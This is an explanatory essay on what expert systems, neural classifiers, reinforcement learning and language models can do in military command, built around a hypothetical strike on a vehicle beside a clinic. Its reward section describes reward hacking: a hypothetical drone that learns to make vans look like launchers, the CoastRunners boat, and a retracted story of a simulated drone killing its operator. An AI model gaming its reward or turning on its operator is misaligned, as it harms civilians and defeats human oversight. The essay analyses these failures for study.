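# Judgement, intuition and responsibility in military AI: what expert systems, deep learning and reinforcement learning can and cannot do in command decisions

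## Command decisions and the kinds of AI offered for them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in drone and satellite images, sort intelligence, suggest targets and draft plans. Most of this software advises people, and some of it steers weapons. Armies tend to describe command as a matter of judgement and experience that resists calculation and for which one named person is accountable. Whether software can take over any part of command depends partly on what commanders do and partly on the type of software, because different types produce their outputs in quite different ways.

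### What a commander decides

Command is lawful authority over forces, including the authority to order violence, together with the duty to answer for it. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how commanders should lead, assigns command to an individual rather than a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates but keep the responsibility. In the manual, deciding means selecting the course of action (a candidate plan the staff proposes) that most favours the mission, and adjusting it as events unfold. It also means knowing whether to decide at all, when, and about what, so a commander who receives three ranked plans still has to judge whether the moment calls for any of them.

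The U.S. Army's 2012 manual *Mission Command* distinguished the art of command from the science of control. It defined the first as "the creative and skillful exercise of authority through timely decisionmaking and leadership", and the second as the systems and procedures that improve a commander's understanding and help to accomplish missions. In 2019 the army dropped both phrases as formal definitions but kept the contrast. Command is more art than science because it has intangible elements that call for judgement. Control, which means regulating forces so that they carry out the commander's intent, is more science than art because it relies on objectivity, empirical methods and analysis. Control covers such questions as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns and what a given shell does to a wall.

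The 2012 manual places rules of engagement and legal considerations with the science rather than the art, listing them alongside fuel consumption as factors that bind a unit, and the 2019 manual adds ethical considerations. Treated this way, they are limits that a staff can look up, so they seem well suited to a computer. Yet the U.S. Army also tells senior commanders to identify and reduce ethical risk before they pass a task down, and concedes that control itself needs some art, since somebody has to judge what subordinates can do and how much will go wrong. Most military tasks seem to involve both art and science, so nobody can use this distinction alone to divide them between humans and machines.

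The staff works between the first reports and the commander's decision. In 2012 the U.S. Army described this work as three steps: processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgement turns knowledge into understanding, with the commander supplying the final judgement. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design study, divides the planning itself into four parts. The staff works out what the mission requires and what resources and constraints it has, drafts several feasible courses of action, and tests each one through wargames, simulations and risk assessments. The last part is the choice between them. Throughout, intelligence officers study the ground and the enemy and predict what the enemy will do, and the plans depend heavily on that prediction. The Center for Army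 Lessons Learned, which writes handbooks on American planning practice, warns that errors from the early steps do more and more damage as planning goes on. For example, if something is wrongly marked on the map as a rocket launcher at the start, every later plan will be designed to deal with a rocket launcher.

Park and colleagues present their system as support for commanders, but they want to automate the whole planning phase, which they define as ending with the choice of a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, draw on wargames at the US Army War College and fear that an army bent on perfecting the science of control with AI will let the art of command decline. They call their wargame evidence anecdotal. Some of the faults they report fit their argument poorly because they are failures at the science. The language models calculated unreliably, reasoned poorly about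 geography and lost track of earlier material. One game in July 2025 used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and faults of this sort are the most likely to shrink in newer systems, though the claim about the art does not depend on them.

### Advisers, weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses or recommends while a person formally decides. Armies have had them since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places them within the well-known military loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For the first two stages, the software parses raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation, and for the third it can generate and rank courses of action. Developers wrote the intricate decision trees of the early systems by hand, but now they mostly train the software on data.

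The Pentagon's January 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system, as given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the distinction depends on who judges what counts as the target. Technical sophistication does not matter, so even a crude weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets.

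People also describe these systems by where the human stands relative to "the loop". With a human in the loop, the system uses no force until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator hesitates or the radio link fails, the first kind of system holds fire, but the second may still attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the US Congress, equates full autonomy with a human out of the loop and contrasts it with human supervision. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is worded more broadly and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop may still count as autonomous under it.

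These terms are changing. An April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine describes present practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. These terms do not specify how much the human understands or influences, which is what people mean by "meaningful" human control.

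### A vehicle beside a clinic

Suppose a commander has ten minutes to decide whether to strike a vehicle parked beside a clinic. A drone has filmed the vehicle, and a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) gives a probability of 0.9 that it is a rocket launcher. A launcher may soon fire or drive away, but if the vehicle is something else, a strike would destroy a harmless vehicle and might kill people in the clinic for nothing.

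As described, the classifier is part of a decision-support system, and the commander is in the loop. The same classifier, unchanged, would become part of an autonomous weapon if it were installed in a drone programmed to attack anything that scores above 0.85 and the drone were released over the district.

### Three ways to reach an output

The oldest of the three families is symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and symbols that people write. Its best-known form is the expert system. Engineers interview specialists and write down what they know as if-then rules; a second component, the inference engine, applies the rules to a list of facts. Three made-up rules would do for the clinic:

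1. If a vehicle has launch tubes and belongs to the enemy, then it is an enemy rocket launcher.
2. If something is an enemy rocket launcher, then it is a possible target.
3. If a possible target stands within 100 metres of a medical building, then refer the strike to a higher commander.

The engine starts with the facts "has launch tubes", "belongs to the enemy" and "30 metres from a clinic". It searches for a rule whose conditions all hold, finds the first rule, and adds "enemy rocket launcher" to the list. The second rule then applies and adds "possible target". That triggers the third, which outputs an instruction for the commander to refer the decision upward. Engineers call this forward chaining. An engine can also chain backward, from a question to the facts that would answer it. Anyone who doubts the result can read the chain and see which rule or fact to dispute.

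Before a symbolic system can reason about a blurred shape on a video, somebody or something has to establish that the shape has launch tubes. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) locate the weakness of symbolic methods in the gap between error-prone measurements and the clean statements that logic requires. Even CYC, a project that spent what they call a "person-century" of effort on writing down knowledge, did not close that gap. Symbolic methods are still useful, however. Navigation software finds routes with symbolic search, and Stadelmann and colleagues repeat a claim that the AI logistics planner of Operation Desert Storm, the American-led campaign against Iraq in 1991, repaid within months everything that the Pentagon's research agency had invested in AI over thirty years.

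Connectionist AI, the second family, uses labelled examples instead of hand-written rules. Suppose people have labelled each of a hundred thousand aerial photographs 1 (launcher) or 0 (anything else). A neural network receives each photograph as a list of pixel values. Each unit, or "neuron", in the first layer multiplies those values by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on, until the last unit converts its sum into a number *p* between 0 and 1. Deep learning is this method with many layers.

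At the start the weights are random, and *p* is worthless. Training repairs this in small steps. For each photograph the program compares *p* with the correct label *y* by means of an error function, commonly

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If the network gives 0.9 for a real launcher, the error is about 0.11. If it gives 0.9 for a bread van, the error is about 2.30, so confident mistakes cost far more than hesitant ones. The program then computes how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the error:

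*w* ← *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*),

where *η* is a small step size. After very many such shifts the developers freeze the weights, measure the network's accuracy on photographs that they held back from training, and put it to work. As a rule it learns nothing further in use.

The 0.9 in the clinic case comes from this procedure. It estimates the probability of the label "launcher" given this image, in conditions like those in the training photographs. The estimate is reliable only if the network is well calibrated, so that about nine in ten of the images scoring 0.9 show launchers. Developers can check this on their held-back photographs, and many networks fail the check until someone corrects them. The mix of vehicles also matters. Suppose half of the photographs in the check showed launchers, but only one in twenty comparable vehicles in the commander's district is a launcher. With a balanced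 mix, a score of 0.9 corresponds to evidence that favours "launcher" by nine to one. Multiplying this by prior odds of one to nineteen gives odds of nine to nineteen, a probability of about 0.32, so the vehicle is probably not a launcher despite its score of 0.9. This calculation assumes that launchers and other vehicles each look the same in the district as in the photographs.

A different problem arises when an image is unlike those the system was trained on. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate it with a curve that a program has fitted to eleven slightly inaccurate points from a parabola. The fitted curve follows the true one well where the points are close together, but strays from it in a wide gap between two points. The program still returns a value in that gap, just as it does elsewhere. An image of a launcher under an unfamiliar camouflage net, or of a civilian lorry carrying pipes,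 may fall into a similar gap in the training data. Methods exist for estimating how uncertain the system's output is, but they require computing time and expertise, and many working systems lack them.

Small error rates also add up. In an industrial inspection task that Stadelmann had worked on, a classifier was right about 95% of the time on single image patches, but each item had up to 30 patches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a 30-patch item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A headquarters that screens thirty vehicles a day with an equally accurate classifier should expect a mistake on most days.

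Reinforcement learning, the third family, needs no labelled answers. The program learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In the clinic case, developers would build a simulator with three available actions: "strike", "wait a minute and look again" and "move the drone for a better view". They would also choose the rewards, perhaps +10 for destroying a launcher, −1 for each minute that passes and −100 for hitting the clinic. The program runs the simulation many thousands of times, at first choosing actions more or less at random.

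One common method keeps an estimate *Q* of the total future reward that each action will bring in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every move:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α* × (*r* + *γQ*′ − *Q*).

Here *r* is the reward just received, *Q*′ is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, *γ* sets how much later rewards count, and *α* sets how far to move the estimate each time. Suppose the current estimate for "wait" is 2. The program waits, loses 1 point for the minute, and arrives in a situation whose best action has an estimate of 6. With *γ* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (−1 + 5.4 − 2), which is 2.24. The estimate rises because waiting led to a situation with a high estimate. Over many rounds, later rewards and losses change the estimates for the moves that led to them, and the policy comes to favour the moves that earn the most reward. Which moves those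 are depends on the rewards and the simulator, both of which people wrote.

In the commander's ten minutes, the expert system would supply the rule about medical buildings and a readable chain of reasons for referring the strike to higher command. The neural network would supply the figure of 0.9. Reinforcement learning would recommend a move, such as one more pass with the drone, because that move earned the highest reward in simulation.

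Chinese writers on AI often call the three schools symbolism, connectionism and behaviourism. Behaviourism includes reinforcement learning, but also cybernetics and robots that react directly to their surroundings. These behaviourist approaches share the idea that intelligence comes from acting and getting feedback.

### Language models, and the trouble with one word

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, combines the second and third families. It is a very large neural network that is first trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The word that actually comes next serves as the label, so the weights can adjust by the procedure described above without anyone labelling examples by hand. The model is then trained by reinforcement learning. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network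 learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. In another, the model works on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or computer code, and is rewarded for correct solutions. To answer a question, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that such systems have learned statistical plausibility rather than truth. That seems right for next-word prediction, but it fits the later training stage less well, because there a checker rewards correct answers, not merely plausible ones. Military questions often have no such checker, because nobody can run a strike twice to see which advice was better. If a commander asks a language model how likely it is that the vehicle is a launcher, and the reply contains "90%", the model has generated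 that figure word by word, like the rest of the reply. The figure may be sensible, but it is not the classifier's 0.9 and needs its own calibration check.

In practice, these families of AI are used together. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir. According to the company, neural networks in the platform detect and track objects in images, other models read text for intelligence, user-written rules trigger notifications, and a language interface accepts questions in plain English. The term "AI" is used for both the whole platform and each of these components. Park and colleagues cite reports that the language model Claude helps to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets within Maven, an American military intelligence platform.

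This is why Wood and colleagues want researchers and officials to avoid the word "AI" as far as they can and name the system they mean. A criticism of one kind of system need not apply to another. Critics complain that nobody can follow a deep network's reasons, but this hardly applies to a system of three written rules. The rules are open to a different complaint, which hardly applies to the network, that they cover only what whoever wrote them thought to include. Definitions of AI also differ. Wood and colleagues adopt one that requires a system to learn from data and improve its own behaviour, which read literally excludes the classic expert system, while Stadelmann and colleagues count symbolic methods as an important part of the AI toolbox. If a minister promises to keep "AI" out of strike decisions, it is therefore unclear whether the promise covers only the classifier or the rulebook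 as well.

Once the kinds of AI are distinguished, the dispute about command comes down to two questions. Can a machine reproduce the human qualities that armies ask of a commander, such as judgement, intuition, common sense, emotion or responsibility? And does the decision need the quality itself, or only the results it usually brings? People often answer the first question and assume the second is settled. Route-finding software lacks a scout's sense of direction, but a convoy is no worse off because it needs only the route. Telling a launcher from a lorry may likewise need only the right result. Facing the families of the dead if the clinic burns is plainly different, and the decision to strike involves both.

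## Judgement: can aims and values be written as rules or rewards?

A classifier may estimate a 0.9 probability that a vehicle in drone footage is a rocket launcher, but the commander still won't know whether to strike. The decision also depends on how bad it would be to hit a harmless vehicle beside a clinic, compared with how useful it would be to destroy a launcher, and the footage doesn't show either of these.

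### Prediction and judgement

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) separate prediction from judgement in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, about the present (what is this vehicle?) as well as the future. Judgement means working out the payoffs, or how good or bad each action would be in each possible state of the world. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Software can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank still has to work out how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief.

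Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) apply this distinction to war in *Prediction and Judgment*. They argue that machine learning has made prediction easier, and that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable because they are used together with prediction. An army that relies more on AI will therefore need its people more. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) illustrates the distinction with a weather forecast. The forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it.

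Judgement has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. People who praise an officer's judgement often mean that she reads situations well and is seldom fooled, but most of that would count as prediction here.

Decision theory combines the two parts in one formula. For each possible act *a*, multiply the probability *p* of every state *s* by the value *v* of doing *a* in that state, and add up the results:

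*EV*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*).

The best act is the one with the highest total, which is called its expected value. In the clinic case, let holding fire be worth 0, hitting a launcher +10 and hitting a civilian vehicle −*k*. At a probability of 0.9,

*EV*(strike) = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *k* = 9 − 0.1*k*.

Striking is better than holding fire only if *k* is below 90, meaning that a mistaken strike is less than nine times as bad as a successful one is good. An officer who sets *k* at 50 gets +4 and strikes. An officer who sets it at 200 gets −11 and holds fire. Both accept the same prediction and disagree only about how bad a mistaken strike would be, so discussing the image further would not resolve their disagreement.

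Better prediction can make such a disagreement irrelevant, though. The limit on *k* is 10 × *p*/(1 − *p*) for any probability *p*. At a probability of 0.99 the limit is 990, and both officers would strike. If launchers are rare in the district and the true probability is only about 0.32, as in the earlier calculation, the limit is 4.7 and both would hold fire. Between these probabilities the decision depends on judgement, and many hard cases probably fall there.

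The sum also depends on values other than *k*. Setting "hold fire" at 0 leaves out the people whom a spared launcher may go on to kill. If sparing a launcher is instead worth −20, striking is better for any *k* below 270. Somebody must also choose which acts to compare. Suppose another pass with the drone would settle what the vehicle is, and we deduct one point for the delay. The commander would then strike only if it is a launcher, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. With holding fire back at 0, the extra pass is better than holding fire whatever *k* is, and better than striking at once whenever *k* is above 10. Its advantage shrinks if the launcher may fire or drive off in the meantime. The formula ranks only the acts it is given, and armies expect a commander to notice when an option is missing.

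### Who sets the price of a mistake

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, regard the choice of these values as the highest act of judgement. In military terms, this means setting objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement. The U.S. Army has listed rules of engagement, along with fuel consumption, under the science of control. Both views can be right, because writing the rules takes judgement, but a staff officer can then look them up.

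Whether software can take over a task depends, for Goldfarb and Lindsay, on how clear the aims are and how much reliable data exists:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

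The clinic case belongs at the bottom right if the district is unfamiliar and officers disagree about *k*. It moves left if there are a few thousand good photographs of local vehicles, and up if a headquarters fixes *k* in advance.

Fixing a judgement in advance also changes who holds power. If a headquarters can define precisely when its units may fire, one judgement covers many strikes and authority moves upward. Authority has to move down when the right answer depends on local detail that only junior people can see. Armed forces have tried the first approach with numerical thresholds. In July 2003 the *New York Times* reported that American air commanders preparing for the Iraq war had needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, and that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved them all. A threshold of 30 is easy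 to program, but it only determined who would make the judgement.

The law gives no value for *k* either. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the ban on excessive harm. "Excessive" implies a comparison, so the law permits something like a weight on harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Attacking civilians on purpose is unlawful whatever the weight. The duty to verify also comes before any weighing of harm, so a commander who could safely take another look may not skip it just because 9 − 0.1*k* is positive.

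Some people object on moral grounds to any exchange rate for lives. Making *k* infinite would express this objection in the formula, but it would rule out every strike, because the chance of error is never zero. A threshold such as "strike only if at least 95% sure, however valuable the target" is more workable. This departs from the formula, under which a more valuable target justifies a bigger risk. The Obama administration's 2013 rules for drone strikes outside active war zones set a threshold of this kind by requiring "near certainty" that no civilians would die. People still have to choose the threshold, but a program can apply it as easily as an exchange rate, so the objection is more about which rule people should write than whether they can write one.

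### Rules taken from experts

Expert systems were an early attempt to write judgement down. In interviews that could take weeks or months, a "knowledge engineer" went through past cases with a specialist, asked what the specialist had concluded and why, and drafted rules from the answers. The engineer then ran the rules on new cases, showed the specialist the errors, and revised the rules.

Writing judgement as rules could work very well in a narrow field. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to diagnose serious infections and recommend drugs. Each rule included a number showing how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. In a test published in 1979, outside specialists rated 65% of its treatment plans acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. Every drug has side effects, so choosing one involves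 values as well as facts. At least some professional judgement can therefore be written as rules.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hoped to do the same for war. In 1983 it announced Strategic Computing, a programme to build a driverless vehicle for the army, a "pilot's associate" to advise fighter pilots, and a battle management system for the navy. Expert systems were central to all three, along with machine vision, speech recognition and faster chips. Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the extra spending at about a billion dollars over ten years. The vehicle followed roads slowly in tests in Colorado, and contractors demonstrated the pilot's associate in simulators, but the forces never put either into use. The navy got a program that tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific Fleet and proposed replacements when one dropped out. This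 task had good records and clear aims, so the uneven outcome fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's table fairly well, though poor machine vision held the vehicle back as much as poor rules did.

Rules are hard to extend beyond such tasks because exceptions multiply. A hypothetical rule might refer any strike within 100 metres of a medical building to a higher commander. It would need an exception for a launcher that is about to fire, unless the launcher is aimed at open sea, and another for a clinic that has closed, unless families are sheltering inside. Twenty relevant yes-or-no facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, about a million. Engineers don't need a separate rule for each combination, because one good rule can cover many, but each new fact may force them to revise rules that worked before.

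In war, the enemy also creates exceptions deliberately. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who in 1985 resigned from a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas pointed out that programmers have to make assumptions about the enemy weapons their software will shoot at, and that the enemy can change some of those weapons on the day of battle. He wrote that military software became reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. The problem is less severe for software that advises on slower decisions, because a staff can overrule a bad rule and fix it afterwards.

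### The argument that practical wisdom cannot be codified

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted trouble of this kind in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). To apply a rule, a person has to recognise that the situation falls under it. If that recognition required a second rule, applying the second rule would require a third, and so on without end. At some point people must see what kind of situation they are in without using a rule. So at least part of an expert's work is not rule-following, and an engineer who asks an expert for the rules will get an incomplete answer.

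Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make a related argument about military AI. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to respond well. Laid out in steps, their argument seems to be this:

1. Deciding well about the use of force depends on noticing what matters in a particular situation, including things that nobody listed beforehand.
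2. No set of rules captures this ability, because rules have exceptions, and recognising an exception is not just a matter of applying another rule.
3. A machine can have only those abilities that people can codify.
4. Therefore no machine can have this one.

The first premise looks right. Wood and Rebera support it with what philosophers call "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier has a lawful target in his sights but the enemy is bathing or enjoying the sun. Some soldiers in this position have not fired. Whether or not they were right, a system that only sorts people into combatants and civilians cannot take account of what made them hesitate.

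The second premise is plausible for decisions about force, and the history of expert systems supports it, but it is hard to prove. MYCIN's designers captured more of a doctor's skill than a sceptic might have expected, and following an incomplete set of rules may still lead to better decisions than relying on a tired officer. Wood and Rebera themselves say that institutional rules are a useful check on snap judgements.

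The third premise is a problem for the argument because "codify" can mean two things. It can mean that people write the ability down as rules. In that sense the premise is true of expert systems and false of neural networks. People recognise familiar faces without being able to explain how, and Agrawal and colleagues use this example to show what machine learning can do without written rules. If "codify" means that the ability can exist in a computer in any form, including billions of trained weights, then premise 2 no longer supports the conclusion, because the failure to write rules for an ability does not show that no network could learn it. Wood and Rebera add that if these human capacities were codifiable, somebody would probably have coded them into the systems already, but the same reasoning in 1990 would have led to the conclusion that computers could never recognise faces.

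The argument from rules is strongest against symbolic AI, which Wood and Rebera set aside as generally transparent. They confine their own argument to opaque systems, mostly those built by machine learning.

They also make an argument that does apply to learned systems, which is that developers cannot possibly train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. That is surely true, but nobody trains officers on every factor either. Officers extend what they have learned to new cases, and trained networks do too, with varying success. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escape the objection about rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. People can test how well a particular system generalises, so a claim about that differs from a claim about what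 is possible in principle.

Learned systems have a further problem with values. The label on a photograph of a launcher records what the vehicle was. To train a network to recognise when a strike is right, developers would need labels for that judgement, which they could not get by inspecting the wreckage. They can either write a reward that stands for what they want or collect people's choices and train the system on them.

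### Rewards and how programs exploit them

Reinforcement learning seems made for this, since its developers specify only how good each result is. The program tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + *γ*³*r*₄ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. This is the expected-value formula extended over time, with *G* in place of *v*.

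Choosing the size of *γ* means judging how much the future matters. Suppose a strike earns +10 at once but turns the district against the army, which brings a penalty of 100 points thirty steps later. With *γ* at 0.9, that penalty counts for only about 4.2 points at the time of the strike, so the strike has a return of about +5.8. With *γ* at 0.99, it counts for about 74 points, and the return is about −64. An engineer who lowers *γ* to make training run more smoothly is also deciding that the army should give less weight to later consequences.

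The larger difficulty is that a reward usually only approximates what people want. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, even if it isn't what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers call the mismatch reward misspecification, and they call it reward hacking when a program exploits it.

Suppose the developers in the clinic case want the program to destroy launchers, but their simulator awards +10 whenever it hits something that the classifier scores above 0.85. The program can also move the drone. Early in training it does so almost at random, and occasionally a bread van seen from a low angle at dusk scores 0.87. The program strikes and receives +10, which raises its estimates for the moves that led there. After thousands of rounds, it reliably moves the drone to angles from which vans resemble launchers, and it earns an excellent total reward without anyone having told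 it to deceive.

The best-known documented case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program they had trained to play it. A human player understands that the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

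A more frightening military story deserves less weight because the U.S. Air Force colonel who told it in 2023 later said that it was a thought experiment and that the air force had never run such a simulation. In the story, a simulated drone kills its operator because the operator keeps denying it points for destroying targets.

Developers can repair a bad reward once they notice the problem. They could make the boat's reward depend on progress along the course, or have a separate, more careful check decide whether the target was a launcher. But each repair, like each new exception in a rulebook, covers only a case that somebody has thought of. This hardly matters where a score captures nearly everything that people care about, as in chess or a simulated dogfight, and reinforcement learning does extremely well there, but no such score exists for a strike near a clinic.

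### Learning values from people's choices

Developers can also try to learn the values from people's choices. This is quite straightforward with the formula from the clinic case. They can show an officer the same scene with different probabilities and ask each time whether she would strike. If she holds fire at 0.9 and strikes at 0.95, her *k* lies between 90 and 190. With many officers and many kinds of scene, a program can fit values for clinics, schools, bridges and friendly troops without anyone writing them down. Training language models on people's preferences works in a similar way.

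This challenges the claim that judgement must stay with people. Agrawal and colleagues assumed, but did not establish, that only humans can exercise judgement. Their reason was that AI had no way to infer what a person values outside simple closed settings. Goldfarb and Lindsay's account of decisions doesn't strictly need that assumption. In a passage quoted by the trade site OODA Loop, they write that people, organisations or technology might each carry out the logic of a decision.

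Choices are ambiguous evidence of values, however. An officer who holds fire at 0.9 may have a *k* above 90. Or she may distrust the classifier and put the probability at 0.5, in which case any *k* above 10 would explain her choice. A program that assumes she believes the displayed 0.9 will then greatly overestimate her caution about civilians. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by asking officers what they believe as well as what they would do, though the answers may not match how they behave under fire.

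The most direct military test of learned values is DARPA's In the Moment programme, which deals with battlefield triage, the choice of whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) launched it for difficult decisions on which experts disagree. Developers usually test AI against known right answers, which the programme's manager, Matt Turek, said is impossible when there is no agreed answer. The programme instead measures how closely an algorithm matches human decision-makers whom others trust. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes algorithms that people would trust to make decisions independently, rather than only give advice.

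Researchers first break a person's style of deciding into measurable attributes. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios to test six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion, sticking to protocol, and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who are not to blame for what happened. In each scenario, some answers reflect a high level of an attribute and others a low level. In a related example from *ALIGN* (2025), the more seriously injured of two patients is a thief. A language model with no further instructions treats the thief first because of the injuries.

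For the programme, the software company Kitware built algorithms that can be adjusted to a particular person. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how a language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute. The software then uses simple arithmetic to select the option closest to that person's profile. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model rates "treat the thief first" at 0.1 for moral desert and "treat the victim first" at 0.9. For a medic whose own level is 0.8, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the software chooses to treat the victim first. For a medic at 0.2, with the same patients and language model, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so it chooses to treat the thief first.

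In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for up to 64 of them. The researchers measured four attributes: how far a participant favours patients who are not at fault, favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current one. Each participant then saw decisions from an algorithm matched to them, an unadjusted one and one set to differ from them. The language models did not differ much in how well the matching worked.

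When participants chose which algorithm to hand decisions to, they picked the matched one over the unadjusted one 85% of the time. Trust ratings also rose with the match, but only weakly. The correlation was about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible because people who only slightly prefer one of two options can still choose it most of the time.

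The participants trusted software somewhat more when it decided as they would have, but neither result shows that the matched decisions were good. A medic who favours comrades will presumably like an algorithm that does the same. Yet the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. At least two of the four attributes, favouring one's own unit and favouring the blameless, therefore measure how far a person leans towards something the law forbids in many cases. Some triage questions have no agreed answer, such as whether to keep searching for casualties, but some of the programme's questions do. An algorithm matched to a person would also need legal limits, which people would have to write as rules.

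In the Moment has since changed direction. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) described a planned move from small units to mass casualties, but according to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and moved to cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a network running. Its stated aim is delegation with no human in the loop, and it has to handle several conflicting attributes at once. The target is now for people to prefer the matched algorithm over an unadjusted one in 85% of choices, up from 60%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes this target as a share of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be far more ambitious than having people prefer one program to another. Medical work has also continued. In October 2025, British and American defence scientists ran tests at sites including Merville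 Barracks and RAF Brize Norton to see whether military medics would trust AI with life-and-death decisions, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*.

If an army used the same method for strikes, it would have to decide whose choices the software should learn from. It could fit the software to each commander, which would preserve the differences between a commander whose *k* is 20 and one whose *k* is 500, along with any faults in their judgement. It could average the commanders' values and apply one that none of them holds. Or it could copy one officer it considers wise, but somebody would have to choose that officer. A reckless value in shared software would affect every unit that uses it, not just the one unit that a reckless commander affects now. But a shared value is easier to inspect and correct than the individual tendencies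 of several hundred officers.

An army might not be the one that decides which values its AI systems follow, because companies train most of the language models that armed forces buy and add restrictions of their own. *When Disagreement Matters* examines disputes including Project Maven and the use of Starlink satellites in Ukraine. It finds that in some cases a private firm could veto a use, while in others the firm's stated limits did not restrict how its technology was used. Whose values shape a military system can therefore depend on a contract and on whether the government can buy from a more willing supplier.

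## Intuition: expert recognition and trained networks

Experienced officers with little time seldom list their options and work out expected values. They look at the map or the ground and see what the situation calls for. Intuition in this sense is fast recognition that comes from experience and is hard to put into words. People who want officers to stay in charge of the use of force often rely on the claim that machines lack it.

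### From coup d'oeil to recognition-primed decisions

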